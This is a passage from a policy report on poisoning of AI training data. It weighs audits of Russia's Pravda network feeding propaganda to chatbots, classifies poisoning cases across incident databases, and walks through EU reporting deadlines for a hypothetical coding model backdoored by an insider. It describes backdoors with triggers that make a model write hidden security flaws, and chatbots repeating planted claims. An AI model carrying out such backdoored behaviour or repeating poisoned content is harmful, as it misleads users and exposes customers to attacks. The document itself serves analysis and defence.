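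The AI Incident Database covers the network in Incident 968, which has 27 reports attached. Its editors wrote that the tactic "manipulates AI training data". Because the database has no field for a poisoner, they listed the network, TigerWeb and the Russian government among the alleged deployers, even though the AI systems in the record are chatbots that other companies run, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

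The record's date is also misleading. The editors chose 24 February 2022, the day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as the campaign's approximate start date. The first Pravda sites appeared that April, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November.

The OECD's monitor also labels the case an incident, on the ground that false information harms communities. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Russian Propaganda Infiltrates Major AI Chatbots* (2025) states that about 33% of chatbot outputs now reflect false narratives, but NewsGuard's 33% figure covered only answers to questions about false claims.

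#### What the audits found

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its testers asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as a malicious user trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. An answer that repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious counted as misinformation.

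Only 56 answers linked to one of the network's articles. About 151 repeated a false claim, so at least 95 did so without linking to the network. In those cases, the chatbots may have picked up the claims elsewhere, since the network mostly copies material from other sources.

Later audits produced very different figures. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports that four chatbots given 13 prompts supported a false claim in 5% of 416 answers. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) covers nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives. But in the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), two models gave 128 answers each and repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of them.

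The choice of questions explains much of this difference. GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, known as data voids, where a chatbot searching the web may find mainly propaganda. A third of NewsGuard's prompts came from its "malign" user. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem because they were too small, but a larger sample of equally unusual questions would not have fixed that. None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users see propaganda.

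Audits that count sources suggest the Pravda network is a small part of the problem. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of answers to 300 queries, but only two links to the network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about the Latvian election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

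#### Training data or search results?

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways, only the first of which is training-data poisoning. A developer may train the model on it, which changes the model's parameters. Or the chatbot may find it in a web search while answering, which changes only the model's input.

NewsGuard's report begins with the network infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" and later discusses saturating their training data, though NewsGuard did not examine any training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* nevertheless treats it as fact that developers trained major chatbots on the network's articles.

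NewsGuard's examples suggest that the chatbots found the articles by searching the web. In one, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. That is too little time for a developer to collect an article, train a model on it and release the model.

Alyukov and colleagues also favour the search explanation. They argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would cite the network in response to many kinds of prompt, but almost all of the 34 answers that cited it came from narrow prompts about obscure claims. This is good evidence against a broad effect, but counting links cannot rule out an effect on training, because a model can repeat what it learned in training without citing anything. Data voids do not explain every case, since hostile sources in the Latvian study appeared most often on well-documented topics. Bergmanis-Korāts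 and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mainly to how AI assistants choose their sources.

The best evidence about training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which searched Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers take training data. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Wikipedia, another common source of training data, may be a second route, since DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles citing the network.

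The text has therefore reached places where developers look for data, but they may discard it before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how its team filtered out the network's domains along with other Russian state propaganda. The team believed that nobody had used such a filter in training a language model before.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from the Pravda network's articles because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has training data that ends in December 2023, before the network published most of them. The researchers instead gave the model the openings of other propaganda articles to see whether it could continue them. It reproduced a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part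 of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

Propaganda can evidently end up in a model's parameters, but its presence in the archive does not guarantee this. The test could also miss some effects, because a model may learn a claim without memorising the article.

DFRLab cites the 250-document study as a reason for concern, but that study does not show how many Pravda articles it would take to change a model's answers about Ukraine. Although 40,000 pages is far more than 250, the poisoned documents in the study trained a model to produce gibberish after a rare trigger, and nothing in the clean data counteracted that training. Pravda articles make claims that many other pages contradict.

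There is strong evidence that the network has affected what chatbots find on the web, but none of these studies shows that it has changed a model. A developer could test for this by turning off web search and comparing a model trained with the network's pages to one trained without them.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "recorded" means people or software working for the scheme have published the classification. "Inferred" means the classification follows from the scheme's definitions or from how its staff have treated similar cases. The NIST column gives only the type of attack.

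| Case | OECD | NIST attack class | MITRE ATLAS | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | AI incident (inferred) | Poisoning (recorded) | Incident (recorded) | Incident (recorded) |
| VirusTotal | AI hazard (inferred) | Poisoning (recorded) | Incident (recorded) | Issue (inferred) |
| PoisonGPT | AI hazard (inferred) | Model poisoning (inferred) | Exercise (recorded) | Issue (inferred) |
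| Pravda network | AI incident (recorded by the monitor's software) | Data poisoning, if it changed a model (inferred) | No case study; Incident if MITRE added one (inferred) | Incident (recorded) |
| The 250-document experiment | AI hazard at most (inferred) | Backdoor poisoning (inferred) | Exercise, if MITRE added it (inferred) | Issue (inferred) |
| An attacker's backdoor that the developer finds before release | AI hazard (inferred) | Backdoor poisoning (inferred) | Incident (inferred) | Issue (inferred) |
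| An attacker's backdoor that someone triggers, causing a customer's financial loss | AI incident (inferred) | Backdoor poisoning (inferred) | Incident (inferred) | Incident (inferred) |
| Accidental contamination that leads to harm | AI incident (inferred) | None, because there is no attacker (inferred) | Outside its scope (inferred) | Incident (recorded for "vegetative electron microscopy") |

The OECD and the AI Incident Database classify every case the same way if a hazard counts as equivalent to an issue. They differ on near misses, but none of these cases is a near miss.

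### The facts behind the disagreements

The schemes differ in the last row because NIST and MITRE cover only attacks, while the OECD and the AI Incident Database require only harm in which an AI system played a part.

MITRE labels PoisonGPT and VirusTotal differently because PoisonGPT was a researchers' demonstration, while VirusTotal happened outside a test. The OECD and the database would treat the two cases alike, since neither has a documented victim. NIST's classes do not depend on whether a case happened outside a test.

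The two rows about an attacker's backdoor differ in the OECD and AI Incident Database columns because only one of the cases harmed anyone. MITRE would call both Incidents.

Harm is the weakest part of the Pravda case. The audits recorded answers to testers, who already knew the claims were false. Atherton and McGregor usually treat a wrong answer that nobody relies on as an issue or a product error, so the audits alone would hardly justify recording an incident. Their guidance on influence operations gives a better basis for recording one. A campaign can be an incident if AI materially helped to create, translate or distribute deceptive content and a source ties that content to harm, including harm to public knowledge. DFRLab reports that the network uses AI tools to produce its articles. But the case could then be an incident because of how the propagandists used AI, even if they never poisoned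 a model.

The OECD's label has a similar weakness. False answers in a test show that chatbots could plausibly mislead the public, which would make the case a hazard. The monitor's software classified it as an incident because it counted the false answers as harm to communities.

The type of attack depends on whether the model changed or only its inputs did. If the Pravda network affected only search results, it did not poison training data, and MITRE would need to list a different technique. The case could still be an Incident in ATLAS, and the harm to a misled user would be the same. The difference matters more to the developer, which can block a website from its chatbot's searches but may have to retrain a model that has learned from the site.

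### Searching only one source

Someone who searched only MITRE ATLAS would find Tay and VirusTotal, with the attackers' methods set out step by step. They would not find the Pravda network or any accident, and they would learn little about who was hurt. They might also conclude that nobody had poisoned training data in the real world since 2020.

Readers of the AI Incident Database would find the Pravda network and people's accounts of the harm. But a search of its descriptions for "poisoning" would miss Tay, and a reader of Incident 968 could easily conclude that the network's effect on training data was established. Cases without harm, such as VirusTotal, may not be in the database at all.

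The OECD's monitor is useful for finding recent news, but its summaries do not always distinguish a campaign's aims from its results. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes thousands of fake sites and Wikipedia clones set up by the Social Design Agency, a Kremlin-linked organisation. The AI-written summary says that the campaign "aims to poison AI training data" and is also "directly influencing AI outputs". The OECD's *AI Chatbot Claude Cites Russian Disinformation Sources in News Responses* (2026) concerns chatbots that cited a disinformation network as a legitimate news source, but such citations are not evidence of poisoning.

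NIST's taxonomy describes what kinds of poisoning are possible and how they differ, but it includes only a handful of real examples and cannot show how common each kind is.

Searching by the name of the event works better than searching for "poisoning", because the same case may appear under disinformation, toxic content or security. MITRE's ATLAS entry for Tay links to record 6, so readers don't have to search for that case. ATLAS has no entry for the Pravda network, so it provides no such link.

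## Should one event carry both labels?

When an attacker poisons a model and the model then harms someone, the event should carry both labels, because each label rests on different facts and the victims are often different. There are serious arguments against this. Some researchers want security and safety reports kept apart, others want to manage both kinds of risk together, and NIST staff have proposed categories that could leave a harmful poisoning case with only the security label.

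### Why keep security and safety apart?

The usual distinction is that security protects a system from attackers, and safety protects people from the system. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to reports of attacks on AI agents, drawing on the views of 23 experts. They observe that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a weakness and an operator who is harmed as a result. Reports of AI harm usually start from a model's failure, such as a biased answer or a privacy leak, and there may be no attacker.

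A security team needs to know how the attacker got access and what weakness they exploited, while someone studying harm needs to know who suffered and how badly. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) adds that harm reporting has no procedure for disclosing a weakness only to the people who must build a defence or withdraw a product. This is a problem in poisoning cases because, although naming a poisoned dataset helps other developers avoid it, publishing the trigger for a backdoor in a released model would let anyone use it.

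Bieringer and colleagues don't think ordinary security reporting is enough either. Programmers can usually fix a software bug once someone finds it, but a weakness in a model may have no reliable fix, and nearly all models share the same basic weaknesses. They therefore want reports to show which weaknesses attackers actually exploit. They also suggest organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so developers have time to prepare.

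These are good reasons for writing two reports, but they don't rule out giving one event both labels. In a diagram by Bieringer and colleagues, AI security incidents are a subgroup of all AI incidents, so an attack that causes harm belongs to both groups. Two overlapping circles would be more accurate, because some security incidents are not AI incidents under the OECD's definition, which requires harm. Bieringer and colleagues count anything that "actually or potentially" jeopardises a system as a security incident, and that includes a backdoor that never causes harm.

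Some of the information also belongs in both reports. Pustozerova and colleagues list what investigators should record about a compromised agent, including its memory, its tools and how much freedom it had to act, and note that investigators could use the same description for safety incidents.

### The American security definition

In 2025 the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide to sharing information about attacks on AI. Raunak and Cihon (2026) use the playbook's definition of an incident in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop that May. That definition repeats the jeopardy test from the U.S. Code but specifies that the danger must be to the AI system itself, another system that it creates or makes possible, or the data that either of them holds. Software written by a backdoored coding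 agent would therefore qualify.

Under the definition in the slides, a policy violation is not enough by itself, so a skipped hash check alone would not count. The definition may also miss the earliest stage of a poisoning case. The U.S. Code covers any information, whereas this definition covers information stored on an AI system or a related one. A dataset that is in a company's general cloud storage and has not yet been used to train a model might not qualify. Raunak and Cihon evidently mean to include such a dataset, since their examples of attacks include data poisoning and compromised datasets.

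They propose two categories of AI incident. In "AI under attack", an adversary compromises the security of an AI system. In "AI-induced" incidents, the use or failure of AI causes harm "aside from compromise of security properties". Under that wording, a poisoned model that empties somebody's bank account belongs only in the attack category. But a later slide leaves out the exclusion and defines an AI-induced incident as one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm, so the bank account case would fit both categories.

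Exclusive categories are practical because they send every case to one team with one set of instructions. Raunak and Cihon plan separate work on each category, with the harm guidance concentrating on national security and public safety. But that guidance could leave out the harm that poisoned models do. Responders would also have to know the cause before choosing a category, and with poisoning they often learn the cause last. The categories may still change, since NIST held the workshop to inform future guidance, and its invitation describes AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk".

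Another workshop presentation, Nelson's (2026) *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, avoids the problem by describing the role AI plays. AI can be the target of an attack, a deceiver (as in stronger phishing) or a force-multiplier (such as an agent that runs an attack campaign by itself). Nelson marks the target role as meeting the definition shared with CISA and the deceiver role as falling outside it. A poisoned model can have more than one role, since it is the target during training and may be the attacker's tool once the trigger appears.

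### Why manage them together?

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe a chain of events that closely fits poisoning. An adversary first compromises a property of the system, such as the integrity of its training data, and the system may then behave abnormally and damage the world around it. The compromise is a security failure and the resulting damage is a safety matter, so protecting people often depends on protecting the system first.

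Qi and colleagues worry mainly that either safety or security will be overlooked. Researchers might campaign for rules on "AI safety" and assume the phrase includes attacks, while lawmakers read it narrowly and write rules that cover only accidents. Something similar happened with medical devices. Manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed legislation on it in 2022. In one technical report on a language model, Qi and colleagues found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and none of those five concerned AI security.

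*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also recommends a single framework for managing both kinds of risk, with monitoring for dangerous malfunctions and signs of compromise at the same time. This is sound advice for poisoning, because the developer may notice only that the model is behaving strangely and should not have to decide whether the cause is an attack before anyone investigates.

Neither work treats safety and security as the same thing, however, and Qi and colleagues give good reasons not to. People can estimate the risk of accidents from how often they happen, but attackers look for the worst case. A low accident rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger from a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears by chance in one of every million prompts. A tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of meeting it (1 − 0.999999^10,000), while an attacker who knows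 the trigger can type it at will.

Measures against attacks can also conflict with measures against accidents. Training a model to resist manipulated inputs can make it less accurate on normal ones. A developer who grouped both risks under one heading might reduce one and increase the other without noticing.

International cooperation is another reason to keep "safety" and "security" distinct. Qi and colleagues point out that Chinese and Russian each use one word for both. In nuclear cooperation, the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because sharing the latter could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Governments that wanted to exchange records of AI harm but keep details of attacks private would face the same difficulty if a single label covered both.

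So the case for joint management supports describing an event's attack and harm separately but in one place, which a single record with both labels would do.

### A rule with two tests

Some schemes already allow overlapping descriptions. The AI Incident Database's guide, for instance, lets editors analyse one event as both a failure and a security problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, let the same harm count towards several monitoring questions, such as how many people of a certain kind suffered it in a year. They classify trends, though, and not single events. Nobody seems to have published a rule that applies a security test and a harm test to every case, but existing definitions supply the parts:

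- **Label S** (security incident) applies if someone's unauthorised interference actually or imminently jeopardised the integrity of training data or of a model.
- **Label A** (AI incident) applies if an AI system contributed to a harm on the OECD's list.

An event can meet both tests, only one, or neither. It carries both labels only if the interference helped cause the harm. If a model trained on poisoned data injures someone because of an unrelated bug, the poisoning is a security incident and the injury is a separate AI incident.

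Label S is deliberately narrower than the legal definition of a security incident. It leaves out confidentiality, which poisoning does not always affect. It leaves out availability because poisoning can make a model useless only by first corrupting the data or the model. It leaves out the policy test because the same poisoned pictures would otherwise get the label at a company with strict rules but not at a company with none. A case without label S can still legally be a security incident, and the developer has to check that separately.

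| Labels | Poisoning example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S and A | An outsider plants a backdoor, and the trigger makes a company's agent send money to a thief | Unauthorised interference led to a financial loss |
| S only | A contractor plants a backdoor in fine-tuning examples, and the developer finds it before release | The data was corrupted, but the model harmed nobody |
| A only | A company's managers order a backdoor in their own model so that it overcharges certain customers | The model's owner authorised the change, but customers lost money |
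| Neither | Researchers poison their own copy of a dataset to test a defence | They had authority over the data, and nobody suffered harm |

Accidental contamination that leads to harm also gets label A alone.

The tests have to be separate because the same tampering can have very different results. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a vision system confuse red and green, which is far more serious in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that has to recognise apples. If both systems were built on one poisoned model, the tampering would be identical, but the harm would depend on how each company used the model. The model's developer could establish that the tampering happened but might never hear about the harm.

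#### Hazards, issues and vulnerabilities

A vulnerability, such as an expired domain in a dataset's list of addresses, gets label S only when somebody exploits it or is about to. Label A follows the OECD in requiring actual harm, so an AI hazard doesn't get it until harm occurs. Near harm therefore counts as a hazard, as do most of the entries the AI Incident Database calls "issues".

These lower categories can be combined with a label. A dormant backdoor in a released model is both a security incident and an AI hazard, so its record should have label S and a note of the hazard. If the trigger appears a year later and someone loses money, the record gains label A and keeps label S. If the categories were exclusive, an editor would have to move the case to another category or leave the harm out.

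Adding the two label totals counts every event with both labels twice. If a register has 40 S labels and 100 A labels, and ten events carry both, it contains 130 events, not 140.

### Poisoning without a break-in

Label S depends on whether someone had authority to interfere with the data, not on whether they broke in. If an attacker buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures, the label applies once a developer downloads them or is about to. Artists who alter their own pictures have a strong case that they acted with authority. Whether the label applies to a newly posted web page remains doubtful, for the legal reasons already given.

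The rule doesn't remove that doubt, but it keeps the doubt from affecting label A. If a chatbot trained on planted pages gives someone false medical advice that leads to injury, label A applies whatever a court decides about the rights of the person who posted the pages. A single label that required an attack would leave the injury unclassified until that dispute was settled.

Motive is less of a problem, because label S doesn't require malice. Qi and colleagues place Microsoft's chatbot Tay in a grey area between attack and accident, because casual users sometimes provoke a system out of curiosity or for amusement. For Tay, the label depends on whether permission to talk to the chatbot included permission to corrupt what it would later say to other people, and it probably did not.

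### When only the developer suffers

Almost every poisoning case uses some of the developer's resources, if only the time of the staff who investigate it. If clean-up costs were enough for label A, as the OECD's wording allows, nearly every event with label S would also get label A, which would then add almost no information.

The rule therefore needs an exclusion, but it should not exclude every loss that falls only on the developer. If a developer uses its own poisoned agent at work and the agent deletes the company's files, an AI system has caused a loss in the ordinary way. It should not matter that the victim also built the system.

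A better exclusion would cover the cost of finding, removing or replacing the poisoned data or model. The deleted files would still count because the agent's behaviour caused that loss. A training run that a developer scraps because of a backdoor would get only label S, however expensive it was. An insider's interference that corrupted the data or model but only wasted computing time would also get only label S. If the insider just stopped the training run, even label S might not apply, although the legal definition could still cover the loss of availability.

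### When nobody knows the cause

If a hospital's model harms a patient by recommending a dangerous dose, label A applies at once. Label S might also apply, but it could take months to find out, so each test has to allow the answer "not known". Recording "no" would treat a lack of evidence as a finding that there was no attack. Label A can also be "not known", for example when a developer discovers a backdoor in a model that customers have used for a year and cannot tell whether anyone has triggered it.

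Bieringer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove what caused a model's behaviour. Poisoning aimed at a subgroup of inputs is particularly hard to distinguish from a problem with no attacker, such as poor data about that subgroup. Even finding a poisoned example in the training data may not prove that the model learned the attack from it.

That last difficulty affects the two labels differently. A deliberately corrupted dataset is enough for label S, because the test covers data as well as models, and nobody has to show that the model learned anything. Applying both labels takes more evidence, because someone has to connect the poisoning to the harm. Until someone does, a register could keep two linked records and merge them later. The AI Incident Database's practice of adding late findings to an existing record would suit this approach.

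### One label and a field for the cause

A simpler scheme would call everything an AI incident and add a field for the cause. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) gives an example from IQT, an American non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies. IQT's 2021 analysis divided 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021 into intentional types, which include data poisoning and backdoors, and unintentional types, which include discrimination and user error. There was no attacker in 95% of the cases, so only about eight incidents involved one.

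With so few attacks, a second label may seem like a lot of work for little benefit. An archive that accepts only harmful events could also record the same information as label S in a cause field with an entry for "unauthorised interference".

The cause field doesn't work when there has been no harm. If a developer finds a backdoor before release, it is not an AI incident under the OECD's definition, so there would be no record in which to enter the cause. Widening "AI incident" to include every attack would solve that, but the total would then mix injuries with attacks that hurt nobody, as a count of MITRE's Incidents already does.

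"Intentional" is also a poor name for a cause. Brennen uses it for incidents that involve an attacker, and classes 5% of cases as intentional. The MIT tracker classes 51% of its incidents as intentional, largely because it includes people who use a working AI system to deceive others. Part of the gap comes from the different periods covered, since fraud with generative AI was rare before 2021. But a fraudster with a voice-cloning tool and an attacker who poisons a model both act intentionally, even though only the attacker interferes with an AI system. Label S separates the two because it depends on what happened to the data or the model.

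The second label adds most when the attack and the harm come to light at different times. A cause field holds one answer, and an editor often fills it in when the harm is first reported, before anyone has looked for poisoning. A separate security test gives someone a reason to look, and an event can meet that test on evidence from the developer's own systems before any victim appears. These advantages largely disappear if a register receives only press reports of harms that have already happened, and the simpler scheme is then good enough. A government that takes reports directly from developers would have much more use for both labels.

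## Who would receive which report, and how soon?

In the European Union, a company whose poisoned model harms a customer may already have to report to both an AI regulator and cybersecurity authorities. The AI report depends mainly on harm, while the security reports depend on damage to data, services or products, which roughly matches the distinction between an AI incident and a security incident. The first security report is due within 24 hours, and the AI report within two to 15 days. In the United States, the same company might not have to report at all, because California's AI law requires reports only in narrow circumstances and the comparable New York and federal rules are not yet in force.

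### The EU's duty for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The provider must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Where appropriate, it must also tell national authorities.

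The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is close to the OECD's for a serious AI incident, and it also leaves out near misses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as any system function that does not perform as intended. A backdoor easily fits that description, so it matters less here that poisoning may not count as a "malfunction" under the OECD's wording.

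"Without undue delay" is vague, but the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives specific deadlines. Providers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Each deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
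|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

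The five-day deadline is the most relevant to a poisoned coding model, but its legal basis is uncertain because the Act's list of harms does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Providers that have signed the code have agreed to report such breaches. A provider that hasn't signed could argue that a breach is a serious incident only if it causes one of the listed harms.

The Commission has published a template for Article 55 reports and says that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Authorities must keep the information, including any trade secrets, confidential.

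### Does Article 73 apply yet?

The Act's other duty covers high-risk AI systems, which include some safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If time is short, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

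It is uncertain whether Article 73 requires anyone to report in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026.

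But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. According to a presentation on the proposed Omnibus, published by the Council of the EU, no AI system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. This is probably right, because a provider cannot know that it has a high-risk system under a definition that does not yet apply. But the presentation is not law, and it came before lawmakers agreed the final text. The guidance on Article 73 was due by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft.

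Article 73 will still not cover many older systems once the postponed rules apply, because a system already on the market by then is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. Retraining a system to remove a backdoor might count as such a change, although the Omnibus does not address this.

The Omnibus also redirects Article 73 reports to the AI Office when the same company makes a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it. The AI Office then passes the information to a national authority. Systems for critical infrastructure are among the exceptions.

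Article 73 also requires a provider that is investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft lists overwriting training datasets as one such change. A provider that finds poisoned examples should therefore keep a copy and contact the regulator before deleting them from the original dataset.

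### How Article 73 limits duplicate reports

If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73(9) requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights law. The provider does not have to send a second report about a death, a disruption of infrastructure, or damage to property or the environment.

The Commission's draft applies this limit to three other laws: the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive on essential services, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial firms. Suppose a poisoned AI system at an electricity company causes a power cut, and a patient dies because a ventilator stops. Under the draft's interpretation, the company reports the power cut under NIS2, but nobody has to report the death under Article 73.

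The draft seems to exempt more providers than the law does. The exemption in paragraph 9 depends on whether the *provider* has an equivalent reporting duty, but the draft exempts whole sectors, such as electricity and water. If a specialist AI company sells a system to a water utility, the utility may have a duty under NIS2 while the AI company has none. In that case, the law as worded does not exempt the AI company.

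Two passages in the draft are also hard to reconcile. One states that a severe disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it. The other limits Article 73 reports about infrastructure systems to fundamental rights. The Commission plans to explain how the laws fit together. Until it does, a provider that is unsure should send both reports.

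Paragraph 9 does not apply to Article 55, so the provider of a model with systemic risk still has to report to the AI Office, even if it has already told a cybersecurity authority about the same incident.

### The EU's security duties

NIS2 covers "essential" and "important" organisations in sectors such as energy, health, banking and digital infrastructure. EU countries implement the directive through their own laws, so details vary. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or online services. Unlike the jeopardy test in the U.S. Code, this definition does not require anyone to have acted without lawful authority.

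Organisations have to report an incident only if it is significant. It must have caused, or be capable of causing, severe disruption to the organisation's services, financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The organisation sends three reports to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another competent authority:

1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident
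2. a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware
3. a final report within a month of the notification

NIS2 has no category for AI developers. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet may be covered as a cloud provider, but one that only publishes models for download may not be.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products. Most of its requirements start in December 2027, but its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product that an attacker is exploiting. It must also report a severe incident that affects the product's security, including one that could put malicious code on users' systems. Both reports go to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

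The Cyber Resilience Act has the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as NIS2. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available, and the one on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The law covers a coding assistant that programmers install, along with the remote processing it depends on, but generally not a model that people use only through a website.

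### A worked example

Suppose an insider at an AI company plants poisoned examples in a coding model's training data on day 0. The examples teach the model to write code with a hidden security flaw when a trigger appears. The company releases the model on day 40. On day 100, an attacker exploits a flaw in code the model wrote to break into a customer's systems and steal personal data, and the customer notices the same day. On day 112, the AI company finds the backdoor and connects it to the breach.

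In this example, the model has systemic risk and the company follows the code of practice. The company also counts as a cloud provider under NIS2 and sells the model as part of an installable coding assistant. The customer is a hospital group that NIS2 covers.

| Day | What happens or is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The insider plants the examples | Nobody |
| 40 | The company releases the model | Nobody |
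| 100 | The attacker breaks into the hospital group | Nobody yet |
| 101 | The hospital group's early warning | Its national CSIRT or cybersecurity authority |
| 103 | The hospital group's fuller notification, and a report on the stolen personal data | The same body, and the data protection authority |
| 112 | The company finds the backdoor | Nobody yet |
| 113 | The company's early warnings under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | CSIRTs, any other NIS2 authority, and ENISA |
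| 115 | The company's fuller notifications under both laws | The same bodies |
| 117 | The company's first report on the serious incident | The AI Office |
| About 133 | The hospital group's final NIS2 report | Its national CSIRT or cybersecurity authority |
| About 145 | The company's final NIS2 report, and its first four-weekly update | The NIS2 authority or CSIRT, and the AI Office |

The company does not have to report anything on day 0 or day 40, because these deadlines all start when someone becomes aware of a problem. It missed no reporting deadline by leaving a poisoned model on sale for 72 days, although it may have broken other rules.

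Article 73 probably doesn't apply. A general coding assistant is not one of the uses in Annex III, and no system may count as high-risk until December 2027. If it did apply, the deadline could depend on whose discovery counts, because the 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the hospital group. The deadline would be day 127 if counted from the company's discovery, but day 115 if counted from the hospital group's, only three days after the company found the backdoor.

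The date of awareness is uncertain under the code too. Suppose the hospital group tells the company on day 105 that the attacker got in through code the model wrote. The company then knows that its model was involved, but not that anyone had poisoned it. If the five days start then, the report to the AI Office is due on day 110, before the company finds the backdoor. The company would probably report an ordinary coding error and would have to correct the report later.

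#### What each recipient learns

| Recipient | Main contents of the company's reports |
|---|---|
| CSIRT or authority under NIS2 | Whether the company suspects a malicious act, how severe the effects are, and technical evidence such as the insider's account activity |
| CSIRT and ENISA under the Cyber Resilience Act | Which product is affected, the general nature of the flaw and its exploitation, and how users can protect themselves |
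| AI Office | Which model was involved, what harm it did, the chain of events from the model's output to the breach, and what the company has done about it |

The company describes the backdoor, the affected model and the corrective measures in all three sets of reports. It also eventually reports the cause under both NIS2, which requires the likely root cause in the final report, and the code of practice, which asks for a root-cause analysis.

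The hospital group and the company both report the breach, but they know different things about it. On day 103, the hospital group can describe the stolen data but may not know that an AI model wrote the flawed code. The company can describe the backdoor on day 115, though it may not know how many patients the breach affected. If the two organisations are in different countries, two national authorities may each have only part of this information.

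The hospital group reports the theft to the data protection authority, but the company has to report the backdoor there only if it has suffered a personal data breach of its own.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Change to the example | AI Office | NIS2 authority | Cyber Resilience Act recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has exploited the backdoor by day 112 | Probably no report | Probably by day 113 | Probably by day 113, as a severe incident |
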